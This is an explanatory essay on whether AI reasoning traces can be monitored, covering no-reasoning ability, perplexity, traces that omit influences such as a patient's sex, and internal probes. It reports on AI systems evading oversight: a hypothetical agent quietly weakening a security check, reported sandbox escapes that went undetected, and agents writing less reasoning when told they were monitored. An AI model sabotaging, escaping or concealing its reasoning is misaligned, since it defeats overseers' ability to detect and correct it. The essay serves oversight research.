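Korbak and colleagues' "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims: a transformer must use its text as working memory on hard tasks, and people can by default understand that text. A large gap between accuracy with constrained reasoning and accuracy with no reasoning supports only the first claim. Even if the model needed the text, a reader may misunderstand it, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

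Korbak and colleagues also point out that a model can write the reasoning it needs for a hard task and leave out the incriminating part. Suppose an agent repairing a large program also decides to weaken a security check. It may need to write thousands of words to find the fault, but none to decide to delete one line. The necessity argument therefore applies to the repair, but it applies to the sabotage only if that also needs extended reasoning.

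They expect many of the most severe risks to require planning, such as a system trying to secretly copy itself to another computer. They leave open whether the worst harms generally require planning, particularly as companies entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that can approve payments could do serious damage with a single wrong approval.

AISI's sandbox tests give some indication of how much complexity matters, though the monitor saw only the model's actions and not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex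 operations. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning.

### How much models can now do without writing

The necessity argument covers fewer tasks as models get better at answering without written reasoning. If an older model scores 90 with free reasoning, 88 under the constraint and 20 with no reasoning, most of its answers under the constraint depended on the text. If its successor scores 90, 88 and 85, almost none of its answers under the constraint had to depend on it. A developer who tests only the free and constrained conditions would see no change between the models.

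AISI's tests suggest that this ability has recently grown quickly, from problems that take a strong student six minutes to problems that take 40 minutes, which GPT-6 Astra solved. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) explains why this matters for oversight. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. An agent that can plan more without text leaves the reviewer less to read.

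A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider set of tasks, including puzzles, causal reasoning and questions about what a person with a false belief will do. It measured the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could have been anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. An earlier AISI estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

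The same researchers had previously used data up to April 2026 to make a median forecast that no-reasoning horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of the range for Astra is above seven minutes.

Astra improved most clearly on tasks that seem to need dependent steps. In one, the model follows a chain of references through a table: A points to F, F points to C, and C points to B. A transformer's layers limit how many dependent steps it can do without writing text, but only long enough chains reach that limit, so a model can get much better at short ones without reaching it. It might also combine links in pairs instead of following them one at a time.

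A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may not require 40 minutes of steps that each depend on the last. The student spends some of that time reading, writing out arithmetic and trying methods that fail. A model that recognises the right method at once could need far fewer steps. It could also score well because it saw the same or similar problems in training.

### Why better prediction may mean less writing

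OpenAI found that no-reasoning ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | preceding text) ).

If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens. If it gives each one 0.5, its perplexity is 2.

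One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down results without their working. A model that has to predict the number after "the share of the population with at least four televisions is" does better if it can calculate 7.2% without writing out the steps. Training on a lot of such text would reward this silent calculation, even if nobody intended it to.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with the finished models' no-reasoning ability, meaning how well they perform without written reasoning. The post concludes that improving perplexity consistently improves this ability, and it urges all frontier developers to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done. Newer models usually differ in size, data and architecture too, so a correlation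 across models can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction itself. OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve no-reasoning ability.

OpenAI's assessment has become less optimistic. In December 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of its frontier training runs, and that monitorability had risen in the early steps. Eleven months later, it concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scaled up. This forecast rests on two indirect measures: how well models perform without written reasoning, and how well they can control their reasoning trace. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, and a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out.

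Models may write less even without a length limit. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them they were being monitored. If their task performance did not drop, a test of accuracy alone would not detect the change.

Written reasoning still raises accuracy a great deal on many problems. If a terse style kept Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems at 88%, at least 43 percentage points of that would have depended on something in the output. Drawing the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra would require measuring its accuracy without reasoning on the same problems.

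### A necessary trace can still omit a cause

Even a trace that the model demonstrably needed may leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on hard classification tasks such as medical diagnosis. They distinguish four situations, which they illustrate with a patient's age:

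| What the model needs to write | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model can diagnose the patient immediately, and its reasoning may only justify that answer |
| Some steps towards the answer | The model must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| Steps in which the influence operates | Age subtly biases the written reasoning and can't act separately from it |
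| A continuous stretch of reasoning about the influence | The model has to work mainly on the patient's age for many tokens in a row |

Emmons and colleagues (2025) had argued that monitoring becomes reliable once a task requires written reasoning. Their experiments supported this, but Bürger and colleagues think those experiments very likely belong in the last row. In the second row, the model needs to write about units but not about age.

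To find answers that required a written chain of thought, Bürger and colleagues made the model respond at once and read the probability of each answer directly from it. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the target answer's probability was below 1%. They then compared how often the model gave that answer after reasoning, with and without a particular patient attribute in the question. They calculated the minimum share of those answers that the attribute must have influenced, as Guan and colleagues do for hints.

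Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the question gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Sex must have influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses (0.10/0.50). If 2% of the correct responses name sex as a factor, the monitorability score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.10 out of 1.

In the actual diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Such failures appeared across four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, including in a further test that examined influences within the written reasoning.

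These results are strong evidence that a reasoning trace can be necessary without being complete. However, they come from harmless tasks, where using a patient's sex may be medically sound and there is no reason for the model to discuss it at length. The method also assumes that an attribute is important enough to mention if it raises the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. It can't identify which individual responses the attribute influenced, so a company could use it to judge a model but not to investigate one disputed diagnosis.

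Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when an influence needs a long enough stretch of reasoning of its own, unless training has taught the model to hide or garble what it writes. They haven't yet tested this. They also note that a model could write unrelated tokens while doing that reasoning, as in the filler experiments.

### Answers that exist before the text gives them

A no-reasoning test checks only whether the model can answer before it starts to write, but the model may reach its answer partway through a trace and then keep writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) found that a model's final answer could be decoded from its activations (the numbers its layers compute) long before the text revealed it.

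Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal state. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and a probe can predict the answer after sentence 20 but a reader can't until sentence 80. The model may have settled on the answer by sentence 20 and used the rest of the trace to check or justify it. It may only have favoured an answer at that point, which later survived a real check. Or the probe may have detected information that the model wasn't using.

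Cutting the trace after sentence 20 and asking for the answer would show whether the model could already give it, and planting an error in sentence 60 would show whether later text could still change it. If the model gives the same answer in both tests, the last 80 sentences probably did little to determine it. A length limit could then remove most of the trace without lowering accuracy or moving any reasoning out of sight, because the missing text hadn't been determining the answer.

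The limit could still remove a monitor's only evidence of a professor's hint, if the model first acknowledged the hint in sentence 60. A trace can also be informative when the answer comes early, since the model might mention the hint in its first sentence and reach its answer right after.

When the text contains no reasoning, a monitor needs access to the model itself. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) studied models that replace written steps with a small number of internal states, which people can't read. Monitors tried to detect whether a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. They could, for example, use probes or turn the internal states back into text. Their success depended less on whether the model reasoned in words than on the task and how much of the model's internals they could examine.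 It mattered, for instance, whether a task's correct answer restricts the reasoning that can support it. Customers of a closed model usually can't examine its internal states, so they would lose information if the model moved from written to silent reasoning.
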